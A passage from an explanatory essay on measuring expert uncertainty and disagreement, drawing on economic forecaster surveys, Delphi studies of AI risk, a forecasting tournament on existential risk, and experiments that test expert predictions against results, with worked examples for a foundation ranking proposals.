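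The European Central Bank has run a similar survey since 1999, with questions on inflation, growth and unemployment up to five years ahead. Vansteenberghe puts the panel at about 90 institutions, of which around 60 answer in a given quarter. They spread their probabilities across nearly six bins on average. Their distributions come mainly from judgment rather than a formal model, which makes them a closer parallel to experts' ratings of interventions.

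Suppose one forecaster gives a 20% chance to inflation of 1–2%, 60% to 2–3% and 20% to 3–4%. If the analyst places each bin's probability at its midpoint, her mean is 2.5 and her variance is 0.4. A second forecaster gives the same three percentages to the bins one point higher, so his mean is 3.5 and his variance is also 0.4. The same responses therefore give both the panel's average uncertainty, 0.4, and its disagreement, 0.25, which is the variance of the two means.

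An analyst could also calculate disagreement from the point forecasts, but Engelberg and colleagues give a reason to prefer the means. American forecasters' point forecasts tended to be more favourable than the centre of their own distributions, and those who gave favourable point forecasts in one survey tended to do so again in the next. Some of the spread in point forecasts therefore comes from differences in how forecasters summarise their beliefs.

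### Whether disagreement can stand in for uncertainty

Most surveys collect only point forecasts, so economists would like to use disagreement as a substitute for uncertainty. In an early test using data from the American survey's first years, Zarnowitz and Lambros found that the spread of point forecasts generally understated uncertainty. They also found that forecasters were less certain about inflation when they expected it to be higher.

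In *Inflation Forecast Uncertainty*, Giordani and Söderlind (2000) took a more favourable view of disagreement. They used the first-quarter American surveys from 1969 to 1999, because the forecasting period in the other quarters' questions was inconsistent before 1981. They found a correlation of 0.85 between disagreement and the total spread, and concluded that disagreement was a good proxy for inflation uncertainty. In the journal version, which used data up to 2001, they again judged it a better proxy than earlier work had indicated (Giordani and Söderlind, 2003).

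Rich and Tracy (2010) matched the point forecasts and distributions of individual American forecasters and found little support for using disagreement as a proxy for uncertainty. *A Closer Look at the Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement* compares the two forecaster by forecaster in the European panel and also reports a link too small to matter economically. Disagreement changed over time much more than uncertainty did, so little could be inferred about one from movements in the other.

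Much of this conflict arises because disagreement is used as a proxy for different things. Giordani and Söderlind's 0.85 is the correlation between disagreement and the total spread, which itself includes disagreement. The correlation between disagreement and the typical forecaster's own uncertainty was only 0.46. If two quantities vary about equally and have a correlation of 0.46, each will have a correlation of about 0.85 with their sum, so the 0.85 gives almost no information beyond the 0.46. Squaring 0.46 gives 0.21, so disagreement accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in the typical forecaster's uncertainty.

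Giordani and Söderlind give two reasons to care about the total spread. A patient whose two doctors give different diagnoses is uncertain, however sure each doctor is. They also show that in a simple market where traders hold different beliefs, prices can depend on the average of the traders' distributions. A foundation might likewise use the total spread to judge how widely a grant's results could range. But to tell proposal B from proposal C, it needs to know how unsure the experts themselves are, and even the most favourable of these studies found a weak link between that uncertainty and disagreement.

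Giordani and Söderlind also found that forecasters far from the rest of the panel were, on average, no less sure of themselves. The correlation between a forecaster's distance from the median and the width of her distribution ranged from −0.29 to 0.41 across years and averaged 0.02. A funder should therefore not assume that the few experts who rate a proposal highly are only guessing.

### Shocks that every forecaster misses

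Lahiri and Sheng (2010), in *Measuring forecast uncertainty by disagreement*, explain why disagreement is a good substitute for uncertainty at some times and a poor one at others. They divide each forecaster's error into a part that all forecasters share and a part of her own:

outcome − forecast of expert i = λ + eᵢ.

Here λ is the effect of events that nobody on the panel foresaw, such as a sudden rise in the price of oil, and eᵢ is the effect of what this expert in particular got wrong. Suppose that the individual parts average zero, have the same variance, and are unrelated to λ and to one another. The variance of her whole error is then

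variance of λ + variance of eᵢ.

If she judges her own accuracy correctly, this sum is her uncertainty. The shared part λ affects every forecaster's error equally, so it cancels when one forecast is subtracted from another. Forecasts differ only because of the individual parts, and in a large panel their spread equals the variance of eᵢ. Therefore

uncertainty = disagreement + variance of the shared shocks.

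The engineer and the sociologist fit this formula. Each stated a variance of 20, of which 4 came from chance and 16 from what only the other knew. Their disagreement averaged 8 instead of 16 because the measured disagreement of a panel of n people is, on average, only (n − 1)/n of its true value. That fraction is a half for two people but 0.95 for 20.

The invented figures below show what happens when the economy becomes less stable.

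| Period | Disagreement | Variance of shared shocks | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Calm, with more varied opinions | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Turbulent | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

While the economy is calm, the variance of the shared shocks hardly changes, so any rise in disagreement comes with an equal rise in uncertainty. In the turbulent period, uncertainty is almost four times as high as in the first calm period, but disagreement is the same. Lahiri and Sheng found support for this account in the distributions from the American survey. Disagreement can even fall in recessions, as Gambetti and colleagues found for American consumers' views of business conditions.

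When an outcome is further away, more of the uncertainty usually comes from shared shocks, so less of it shows up as disagreement. For example, a forecast of this year's inflation is exposed to a year of unforeseen events if it is made in January, but only a few weeks of them if it is made in November. A foundation that used disagreement to judge how uncertain its proposals were would therefore tend to make long-term proposals look safer than they are. It would also misjudge the relative uncertainty of a proposal that depends on the next election and one that does not, since all the experts on the first may make the same guess about who will win.

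The formula assumes that experts judge their own accuracy correctly, so it fails for the confident camps on proposal C, where it would give the shared shocks a negative variance.

### What the bins and the panel do to the figures

A change in the questionnaire can look like a change in beliefs. The American inflation question had bins one percentage point wide until 1981, two points wide for the next decade, and one point wide again from 1992. If a forecaster puts all her probability in one bin, and the analyst assumes that it is spread evenly within the bin, her variance is a twelfth of the squared width, or 0.08 for the narrow bin and 0.33 for the wide one. The difference is about half the typical forecaster's variance over the whole period, which was about 0.5.

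Giordani and Söderlind reduced the problem by fitting a bell curve to each forecaster's answers. They also merged the narrow bins into wide ones for every year, and their main results held. Vansteenberghe shows that measured uncertainty in the American survey shifted because the organisers halved the bin widths in 2014. Someone who ignored that change might attribute the shift to the inflation target that the Federal Reserve announced in 2012.

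The bins at the two ends have no outer limit, which causes problems when the outcome is extreme. In 1985 the American panel put 60% of its probability in the lowest bin, "below 4%", and Giordani and Söderlind dropped that year from their analysis. In Europe in 2022, many forecasters put probability in the top bin, "5% or more". Vansteenberghe closes that bin at 10.62%, the highest inflation in the data, and so treats all the probability in it as if it sat at the midpoint, 7.81%, whether the forecaster had 5.5% or 10% in mind. He regards the uncertainty measured in those rounds as only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

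Rounding matters most for people who are nearly sure. Someone might believe that one bin has a 92% chance and each neighbour 4%. If the bins are one point wide, the variance of that distribution is 0.08. She may round her answers to 100%, 0% and 0%, which gives a variance of 0, or to 90%, 5% and 5%, which gives 0.10.

Panel membership also changes over time. More than 50 people answered the first-quarter American surveys of the early 1970s, but only 14 did so in 1990, before numbers recovered to about 30. Some people are consistently more certain than others, so average uncertainty can change when members join or leave, even if nobody has changed their mind. If half of a panel has a variance of 0.2 and the other half 0.8, the average is 0.5. If half of the less certain group leaves, the average drops to 0.4. An organiser who repeats a survey should compare the answers of people who took part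 both times.

A few unusual answers can also dominate the figures. Average disagreement in the American survey was 0.66 with the ordinary formula, but 0.35 with the measure Giordani and Söderlind preferred, which is based on the distance between the 16th and 84th percentiles. Their measure makes sense for tracking inflation, where an extreme answer is often a slip. It is a poor choice for a funder looking for minority enthusiasm, because three enthusiasts on a panel of 20 would fall outside those percentiles and not affect the result.

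Respondents can misread even a question they answer every quarter. The American survey asks how much the average price level of one year will exceed the average of the year before. Giordani and Söderlind, who admit that they misread the question themselves for some time, suspect that some forecasters instead estimated the rise from the start of the year to its end, which is harder to predict.

### Ranges that were too narrow

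The most serious problem is poor calibration. Giordani and Söderlind built ranges around the panel's mean forecast and counted how often actual inflation fell inside them.

| Source of the width | Years inside a 95% range | Years inside a 66% range |
|---|---|---|
| Total spread | 90% | 58% |
| Typical forecaster's uncertainty | 84% | 35% |
| Disagreement | 61% | 29% |

Ranges based on the typical forecaster's own uncertainty were much too narrow. They should have been slightly too wide, because a panel's mean is usually more accurate than its members. The simplest explanation is that the forecasters were overconfident, although about 30 years of data is a small sample. The total spread did best, probably because it includes disagreement, which made up for the forecasters' narrow ranges. Disagreement alone did worst, which is further evidence against using it to set the width of a forecast's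 range.

Uncertainty may also depend on the size of the forecast. In the European data for 1999–2026, the distance of the panel's inflation forecast from the official target of 2% explained about 70% of the changes in average uncertainty. Vansteenberghe found almost no effect when forecasts were below the target and a strong one when they were above it. Giordani and Söderlind also found that uncertainty rose with expected inflation, but Rich and Tracy did not. Vansteenberghe argues that such negative results occur because the effect cannot appear when expectations stay close to the target. This is plausible for Europe before 2021 but less so for the American survey, which covers the high inflation of the 1970s.

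He proposes dividing the width of each distribution by the normal width for a forecast at that distance from the target. The ratio shows whether a forecaster is unusually unsure for that distance. The original width is still needed, because people who set wages or prices care about the full range of possible outcomes, whatever the reason for it.

### A test with AI advisers

These studies follow a few quantities over many years, while a foundation compares many proposals at once. *When AI Advisors Agree* (Ramdowar, 2026) reports a comparison more like the foundation's. Seven AI advisers, all versions of Google's Gemini models instructed to follow different investment approaches, predicted the returns on 232 assets, mainly company shares, over about three months. They did this four times between April and July 2026, producing 928 outcomes. Ramdowar sorted the forecasts into four equal groups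 by how much the advisers disagreed, and compared the error of the advisers' average forecast with the error of a forecast of no price change.

| Disagreement among the advisers | Average error of the advisers | Average error of "no change" |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 10.31 | 9.89 |
| Second quarter | 13.14 | 13.09 |
| Third quarter | 16.10 | 15.81 |
| Highest quarter | 21.05 | 21.15 |

The errors are in percentage points. The advisers were more accurate when they agreed, and their error (second column) doubled between the quarter of assets with the least disagreement and the quarter with the most. The error of the no-change forecast, which makes no use of the advisers, doubled too. The advisers agreed about assets whose prices move little, and anyone's forecast for such assets will be close. Past price swings predicted accuracy even better than disagreement did, with an average error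 of 7.97 for the quarter of assets with the steadiest recent prices. But that advantage came mostly from the first of the four rounds and vanished when Ramdowar left that round out.

The test could not have shown much skill, because half of the advisers' average forecasts were within about 3 percentage points of zero, and a forecast of 3% can be at most 3 points more or less accurate than a forecast of no change. Over all 928 outcomes, the advisers were no more accurate than the no-change forecast, with an average error of 15.15 compared with 14.99. A panel with real knowledge might show a different pattern. Ramdowar also founded the company that runs the advisers, chose the analysis after a first look at the data, and had only four overlapping periods, although his finding that the advisers' agreement adds so little does not favor his product.

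Whether agreement about direction predicted accuracy depended on how the answers were combined. When at least six of the seven advisers agreed on whether a price would rise, fall or stay flat, they were right 53% of the time. When fewer agreed, the direction of their average forecast was right 44% of the time, but the direction most of them chose was right 54% of the time. The two can differ because one adviser who predicts a large fall can pull the average below zero while four others expect small rises. An organiser who wants to know whether agreement predicts accuracy should therefore try more than one way of combining the answers.

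### Asking for a range on an intervention

For most interventions, nobody will ever learn the true effect, or even what would have happened without the money. The foundation therefore can't estimate the variance of shared shocks from past errors, as economists can, and has to ask the experts how unsure they are. It also can't check how often the true effect falls inside their ranges. Professional forecasters saw the outcome every year and still gave ranges that were too narrow, so it would be prudent to treat the experts' ranges as a minimum estimate of the uncertainty.

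Few experts would fill in ten bins for each of 105 research areas. Three numbers for each proposal take less time and avoid the problem of bin widths. For a programme to prevent deaths from fire, the foundation could ask:

> Suppose we spend $10 million on this programme over two years. By what percentage would it reduce deaths from fire in the region over the next ten years, compared with what would happen without it? A negative number means it would increase them.
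>
> Low estimate: there is a 1 in 10 chance that the true figure is below this.
>
> High estimate: there is a 1 in 10 chance that the true figure is above this.
>
> Middle estimate: the true figure is equally likely to be above or below this.

The low and high estimates come first so that experts are less likely to pick a favourite number and add a small margin on each side. For a bell curve, the distance between the two is about 2.56 standard deviations, so the foundation can divide it by 2.56 and square the result to get each expert's variance. Its four proposals might then look like this:

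| Proposal | Low, middle and high estimates (%) | Average uncertainty | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | all 8, 10, 12 | 2.4 | 0 |
| B | all 0, 10, 20 | 61 | 0 |
| C | ten 1, 2, 3; ten 17, 18, 19 | 0.6 | 64 |
| D | ten −4, 6, 16; ten 4, 14, 24 | 61 | 16 |

The middle estimates average 10 for every proposal, but the proposals differ in the other two columns. The foundation should also compare each range with its middle estimate. An expert who answers 20, 40 and 60 has 400 times the variance of one who answers 1, 2 and 3, although both think the effect could plausibly be 50% above or below their middle estimate.

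When an expert's beliefs are lopsided, her middle estimate can be far from her mean. If her low, middle and high estimates are 0, 2 and 30, weighting them 30%, 40% and 30% gives a rough mean of 9.8. Even this method can leave out a small chance of a large effect. An expert who sees a 5% chance that the programme would cut deaths by 60%, and otherwise expects no effect, can honestly answer 0, 0 and 0, although her mean is 3. For proposals with a small chance of great success, the foundation should add a question about the chance of a very large effect, such as a cut of more than 50%.

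## Surveys repeated after experts have seen one another's arguments

Ten of the foundation's experts expect the programme in proposal C to cut deaths from fire by about 2%, and ten expect about 18%. In a Delphi survey, the organiser would show everyone the others' anonymous answers and reasons, then ask them to answer again.

Whether the gap narrows should depend on its cause. If the pessimists expected local officials to block the programme and now learn that the officials have agreed to it, they have no reason to stay at 2%. But the camps may instead have different models of how the world works. One may believe that households keep up new safety habits after the staff leave, while the other believes that they soon stop. If the existing evidence fits both views, each camp can read every argument and keep its estimate. Differences in values should also remain in overall ratings.

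### Why convergence alone proves nothing

Experts may also change their answers because they don't like to stand out. Suppose everyone moves halfway towards the panel's mean of 10% on C without learning anything. The camps are now at 6% and 14%, and disagreement has fallen from 64 to 16. If the true figure is 13%, the experts' average squared error has fallen from 73 to 25, and the organiser could truthfully report that individual experts became more accurate. But the panel's mean is still 10%, as far from the truth as before, so the whole improvement of 48 comes from the fall in disagreement.

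An expert who thinks her colleagues know as much as she does may reasonably move her answer towards the mean. But the organiser learns nothing from this change, because she could have averaged the first answers herself.

The direction in which experts change their answers is more informative than how much they converge. When the pessimists learn about the officials, they move to 18% and the optimists stay put, so the panel's mean rises from 10% to 18%. Experts who combine separate pieces of evidence may even finish outside the range of their first answers, which can't happen if they only move towards the mean. For example, the two experts who each start at 80% should both finish at about 94%.

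The organiser could also show half of the panel only the others' numbers and the other half only their reasons. If both halves converge equally, the reasons probably had little effect. In either case, the organiser should keep the first answers. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) tested the method on panels of language models that estimated risks from supplied evidence. The spread within a panel showed where disagreement was largest but only partly tracked uncertainty, and mediation between members narrowed it further. The first-round spread was a better sign of uncertainty than the final spread. People may behave differently, but a second round can hide their first disagreements too.

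### A Delphi study of 24 AI risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks, ranging from discrimination to AI-enabled weapons, in three rounds between September and November 2025. Experts rated the severity only of risks in areas they said they knew, so between 34 and 163 people qualified to rate each one. After the first round, the organisers showed the experts histograms of the panel's answers, anonymous comments, and summaries of those comments.

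For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to address the risks.

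The table shows the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual. "Dangerous capabilities" are abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could let an AI system cause mass harm, and "competitive dynamics" means a race between developers or states.

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
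| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | between 5% and 10% |

A survey that took one rating per risk might have produced a tie among these five. The full distributions show that the experts gave dangerous capabilities a much higher chance of catastrophe than false information, although the mean severities differ by only 0.05.

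The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. With pragmatic mitigations, five stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%. Saeri and colleagues warn that these are averages of what experts believe, not measured frequencies. The panelists were AI risk specialists, some of whom volunteered, and volunteers may be more worried than other specialists.

### Splitting one risk's total spread

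The published figures allow a rough split for the question of whether dangerous capabilities will cause a catastrophe. Count a catastrophe as 1 and anything else as 0. An expert who gives it a probability p then has a variance of p(1 − p). The panel's average probability is 21.5%, so the total spread is

0.215 × 0.785 ≈ 0.17.

Disagreement is the variance of the experts' probabilities, which one can estimate from the 95% confidence interval for their mean, 16.9% to 26.4%. A 95% interval is usually about 3.92 standard errors wide, so the standard error is about 2.4 percentage points. Multiplying it by the square root of the number of experts gives the standard deviation of their answers. If all 120 people who claimed expertise in this risk answered, the standard deviation is about 26.5 points and disagreement is 0.265 squared, or about 0.07. That leaves about 0.10 for average uncertainty,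 so disagreement makes up about 42% of the total spread. Of the whole panel, 79% completed all three rounds. If only that share of the 120 answered, disagreement makes up about 33%.

Since no one can answer below 0%, a standard deviation larger than the mean also shows that a few experts must have answered far above the average. For instance, a panel in which three quarters of the experts say 6% and one quarter says 68% would have almost exactly this mean and standard deviation. The real answers are probably less neatly divided, but the mean of 21.5% may still be far from most of them.

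Disagreement's share, calculated the same way, is 23–29% for competitive dynamics and 45–57% for power centralisation. If a panel's members judge their own accuracy correctly, this share should average no more than about 50%. The experts may therefore have been overconfident about power centralisation, but one risk is too little evidence to show it.

### How far the experts converged

The study's report gives the experts' final answers but not how their spread changed between rounds, so readers can't tell from it whether the discussion narrowed the experts' differences. Saeri and colleagues have released their data, and comparing the rounds would be a useful addition.

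As with the economic forecasting panels, the comparison should cover only people who answered every time, in this case the 214 experts who completed all three rounds. The survey form also filled in each expert's earlier answers to save time. An expert who was too busy to reconsider would have repeated them, so stable answers are weaker evidence of firm beliefs.

Saeri and colleagues counted a consensus on who was vulnerable to each risk, or who was responsible for addressing it, when at least 90% of the answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were equal to it. (Their supplement gives the second figure as 50%.) Groups with a median of "extremely vulnerable" met this standard 81% of the time, compared with 14% for "moderately vulnerable". Some of the difference comes from the scale. Because 5 is the highest rating, a median of 5 requires about half of the experts to choose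 it, which nearly meets the second condition, whereas a median of 3 doesn't require any particular number of 3s.

### Empirical and normative disagreement

Saeri and colleagues describe the remaining disagreement about vulnerability as largely empirical, because better evidence could in principle show who is exposed to a risk. They consider disagreement about responsibility largely normative. For example, whether companies that supply computing power should be held responsible for harm caused by interacting AI systems depends on how much blame one assigns to distant causes.

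Two experts could expect the same harm from AI and still disagree about who should bear responsibility for it. In the comments, one expert compared general-purpose AI to a knife and argued that users should bear more responsibility than developers, since a manufacturer held liable for knife crime would end up making blunt knives. Another compared AI to social media and thought that the platforms should bear most of the burden.

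However, the study's definition of responsibility combined an actor's obligation to deal with a risk, its capability to do so and its causal influence. Obligation is normative, but capability and causal influence are mostly factual. Two experts could therefore give different ratings because they disagreed about what a cloud provider was able to do. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask about these parts separately. If they had, they could have measured how much of the disagreement was normative.

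In judging severity, the experts disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe, especially for risks without historical precedents. Commenting on AI systems that pursue their own goals, some experts thought disaster was unlikely but could come quickly, while others considered the whole idea implausible with current designs. More survey rounds might not have led these experts to agree, because they disagreed about what kind of thing an AI system is.

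### What the study can't tell a funder

Saeri and colleagues asked the experts to compare two futures rather than rate individual mitigations, so the experts did not say which measures would work, how much they would cost or which to adopt first. The organisers also kept the description of "pragmatic mitigations" short, so one expert may have imagined strict licensing and another a voluntary code. If their answers differed, they could have been judging different policies rather than disagreeing about the same one.

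The drop in risk between the two scenarios is weak evidence about which problems are easier to address. The chance of catastrophe fell by more than half for competitive dynamics but only by about two fifths for power centralisation. Saeri and colleagues point out that the largest drops in percentage points occurred where the risk started high and so had more room to fall. A funder would still need a separate survey of particular interventions, which the researchers suggest as a next step.

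### A tournament that paid people to persuade one another

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was a harder test of whether argument changes minds. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 169 people took part from June to October 2022. Some were experts on topics such as AI, biological risks and nuclear war, and the others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. Participants could earn money for good forecasts and for persuading others.

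The median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, while the median superforecaster gave 1%. In percentage points, the two groups were furthest apart on AI. A reader of the announcement listed the superforecasters' figure for extinction caused by AI as 0.38%. Saeri and colleagues cite roughly 3% as the tournament's estimate. That figure presumably comes from the experts, and if so, it was about eight times the superforecasters' figure.

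The participants' views converged only slightly over four months of argument. The Forecasting Research Institute found that few of them changed their minds, even among the most active and despite the payments.

The disagreement may come from general views of how dangerous the world is, rather than from facts about AI that only some forecasters knew. People who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for biological risks and nuclear war. The forecasters most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 indicators for the next few years, but disagreed much more about the end of the century.

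Participants who commented on the announcement suggested more ordinary reasons why the exchange changed few minds. One had waited more than a week for replies and had forgotten much of his own reasoning by then. He also found many of the others' notes hastily written. Another doubted that comment threads were suited to such complex topics and had wanted to arrange calls. According to a third reader, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. A better exchange might therefore have changed more minds.

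In a later report on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but both underestimated progress in AI, which shows that the two groups can agree and still be wrong. Their short-term record gives a funder little reason to trust one group over the other on extinction. This is unsurprising if the worried and unworried forecasters expected much the same things in the short term.

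### What people disagree about

Exchanging arguments should have helped more if the disagreement about AI risk came mainly from facts that only some people knew. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) provides some evidence that the disagreement has other sources. The study, first released in December 2025 and revised in September 2026, covers what guests said about AI on 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast.

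Language models broke each guest's argument into premises of five types: definitions, current facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, and values. The models then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and looked for premises that could not both be true. They also identified the "root" differences, which would remain even if the two sides resolved all the others.

| Debate | Cause and effect | Forecasts | Current facts | Values |
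|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 40.1% | 25.7% | 19.0% | 11.1% |
| Jobs | 37.8% | 47.8% | 7.5% | 6.7% |
| Human relationships | 42.3% | 10.7% | 6.9% | 33.4% |

The figures are average shares of the root differences, except the 33.4%, which Koçak and colleagues give as a share of all differences. Most of the remaining differences concern definitions.

In the debate on existential risk, Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks advanced AI can't be controlled in the long run, both treat human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure. In the debate on relationships, the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doubts that an artificial companion can be as valuable as a human one. He doesn't dispute the reductions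 in loneliness that Eugenia Kuyda reports from AI companions, so better data on loneliness would do little to resolve their disagreement.

Koçak and colleagues suggest that research can narrow disagreements about causes and time can settle disagreements about forecasts, while disagreements about values call for negotiation. That may be true in the long run, but a factual question can go unanswered for decades. They mention an earlier project in which opponents on AI risk worked together for months and hardly converged, although the project also traced their dispute mainly to causes and forecasts.

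These results come from podcast guests rather than a survey panel, and most of the guests were not answering one another. Speakers tend to leave their values unstated, so the models had to infer 42.5% of the value premises from the rest of the argument. Any they missed would make values look less important than they are. The debate on relationships was also too small for its excess of value disagreements to be statistically significant. An organiser could get better evidence by asking experts in the last round what would change their minds. An expert who names a possible trial result has a different kind of disagreement from one who says nothing would change their mind.

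### A protocol that doesn't require agreement

The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is a modified Delphi method for estimating quantities. Each expert first studies the question and gives a private estimate. The experts then see one another's answers, discuss the evidence and check that they understand the question the same way. Afterwards, each gives a second private estimate, and the organiser combines these mathematically. Experts don't have to reach a consensus or change their estimates, so they are under less pressure to give way than in a meeting that must end with one agreed number.

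Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use the protocol to estimate how much harm AI could add in areas such as cybercrime. They divide a risk into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that each step of an attack succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack. Experts give a most likely value and a range for each quantity, for attackers with and without help from AI. A computer then draws values from these distributions many thousands of times and calculates the total damage each time, so the final result reflects both the experts' uncertainty and their disagreement.

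An organiser who does this should keep each expert's answers together. Otherwise the connection between them is lost, as it is in O'Brien and colleagues' promise score. Suppose one expert expects 10 successful attacks costing $1 million each, and another expects 100 costing $10 million each. Their totals average $505 million, but if the computer chooses an expert at random for each quantity separately, the average falls to $302.5 million. People who are pessimistic about one quantity may well be pessimistic about the others, just as forecasters in the tournament who were pessimistic about one risk tended to be pessimistic about other risks.

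A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), compares the width of each expert's range with how far her estimate is from the rest of the panel's. An expert whose estimate is far from those of equally well-informed colleagues, and who can't say what those colleagues have missed, should usually give a wider range. Some experts appeared to do this, while others may have been consistently overconfident or underconfident.

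The experts also differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't go above 100%. An organiser who ranks questions by the spread of their answers should therefore not compare the two kinds of question directly.

### Whether asking for probabilities hides what researchers think

In March 2026, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London objected to this whole approach. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, they argue that surveys asking AI researchers for predictions mask the diversity and uncertainty normal in science. They mainly criticize a 2023 survey that asked 2,778 researchers for, among other things, the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control over the future. They object that such a question treats researchers as if they had privileged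 knowledge of the future and leaves no room for those who would describe the risks in other terms.

Their own survey, which received 4,260 usable responses in the summer of 2024, included the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Researchers answered in their own words. The most common worry, malicious use, accounted for only 10.6% of the answers, and existential risk for 3.4%. A survey limited to questions about extinction would have missed most of these concerns.

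An expert who gives extinction a 10% chance has stated how unsure she is whether it will happen. If the organiser publishes everyone's answers, readers can also see how much the experts disagree. A report that gives only the median can hide both. For outcomes with several levels, Saeri and colleagues asked for full distributions because, they argued, a single category would conceal the experts' uncertainty.

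The question about the greatest worry also records only which risk each researcher puts first, so the 3.4% doesn't measure how likely researchers think existential risk is. If every researcher thought there was a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction, but each was more worried about something already happening, none of them would name extinction, and a reader might conclude that they all dismissed it. In the Delphi study, too, overreliance on AI was the panel's eighth most common concern but ranked 20th for severity.

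This reply only partly answers the objection, because the wording of a question can determine the number people give. In a public survey connected with the persuasion tournament, people's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the question used odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be weaker among the experts and superforecasters, who had more settled views or more practice with probabilities, but the tournament had not tested this. An organiser could test it by asking a random half of the panel for odds and the other half for percentages. She could also begin with an open question, so that experts can name risks or interventions missing from her list.

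## Experiments that check expert opinion against known results

A survey can show which interventions experts favour, but not whether the experts are right. In a few studies, researchers asked people to forecast the effects of several interventions, then tested the interventions and compared the results with the forecasts. These studies are closer to the foundation's problem than the similar check economic forecasters face every year, because they compare many interventions at once.

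### Forecasts that came close

In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked academic experts and non-experts to forecast how hard people would work on a simple task under 15 treatments. Some treatments changed the payment for each unit of work, and others relied on psychological motives. The experts' average forecast was close to the actual results and more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts.

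This percentage is less impressive than it sounds. Suppose the average forecast typically misses each treatment's effect by as much as the standard deviation of the experts' forecasts. If those forecasts follow a bell curve, the average beats only about half of the experts on any one treatment. Over 15 treatments, it beats about 96% of them, because few experts are lucky often enough to keep up. This assumes that an expert's deviations from the average are unrelated across treatments. A foundation that relies on its panel's average should therefore expect it to help over a whole list of proposals, but not on each one.

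In DellaVigna and Pope's study, experts as a group forecast the treatments' effects more accurately than non-experts, but they were no better at ranking the treatments. If three treatments raise output by 2%, 4% and 6%, a forecast of 3%, 5% and 7% has much smaller errors than a forecast of 20%, 40% and 60%, but both give the correct ranking. A foundation that wants only a ranking may therefore gain less from expertise than it expects. However, anyone can understand a payment for extra work, and non-experts would probably do worse on technical proposals, such as those about encrypted computer chips.

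A much larger collection of forecasts comes from the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website that gathers predictions of research results. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed all 100 projects posted there from 2020 to 2024, which received 53,298 forecasts. Of these projects, 66 had results. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast was still quite predictive of the actual effect.

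Overestimation can change a ranking when the foundation compares an untested proposal with one whose effect it already knows, such as A. If experts typically forecast twice the true effect of untested ideas, an idea that would cut deaths by 6% gets a forecast of 12% and ranks above A, which cuts them by 10%. If overestimation inflates every proposal equally, the ranking stays the same.

Academics were slightly more accurate than other forecasters, but expertise in a study's field did not improve accuracy. People who forecast well on one study tended to forecast well on others. If four of 20 experts are enthusiastic about a proposal, the foundation should therefore check how accurate those four experts' past forecasts were, and give less weight to whether they specialise in the subject.

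### The gym study

Experts did much worse at predicting the results of a gym attendance study published in 2021 by Katy Milkman, Angela Duckworth and colleagues. It was a megastudy, which tests many interventions at once on one large group of people, using the same measure of success. According to *A Crowdsourced Megastudy of 12 Digital Single-Session Interventions for Depression*, the researchers randomly assigned 61,293 members of a fitness chain to 53 interventions. The programmes lasted four weeks, and the gyms recorded each visit, as Penn Today describes.

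Ventura Breeze's *Physical activity* reports that researchers asked more than 300 experts which exercise programmes would work best, and that the experts' predictions did not match the programmes with the most gym visits. Small rewards for returning after a missed workout raised weekly visits by up to 27%. Other successful programmes let people choose whether to see their rewards as gains or losses, or told them that most Americans exercise and that the share is growing.

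The experts also greatly overestimated the effects. They expected the average programme to add 2.5 gym visits a week, according to *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022), but the results suggest that it added about one visit every six weeks, which makes the forecast about 15 times too high. Predicting no effect for any programme would have missed the average by only 0.17 visits a week, while the experts missed it by 2.33. Behavioural scientists came much closer in a study of text messages about flu vaccination, where they predicted 4.5 extra vaccinations per hundred people and the result was 2.1.

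Despite the mismatch in the gym study, the experts may still have known something about which programmes were better. The study had at most about 1,150 people per programme on average, and Collins points out in *Megastudy scepticism* that only 13 of the 53 programmes differed detectably from any other programme. Even the best one was statistically distinguishable from fewer than half of the others.

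Noise of this kind weakens the correlation between forecasts and results. A measured effect is the true effect plus an error, and if the error is unrelated to the forecasts,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of the variance in measured effects that is real).

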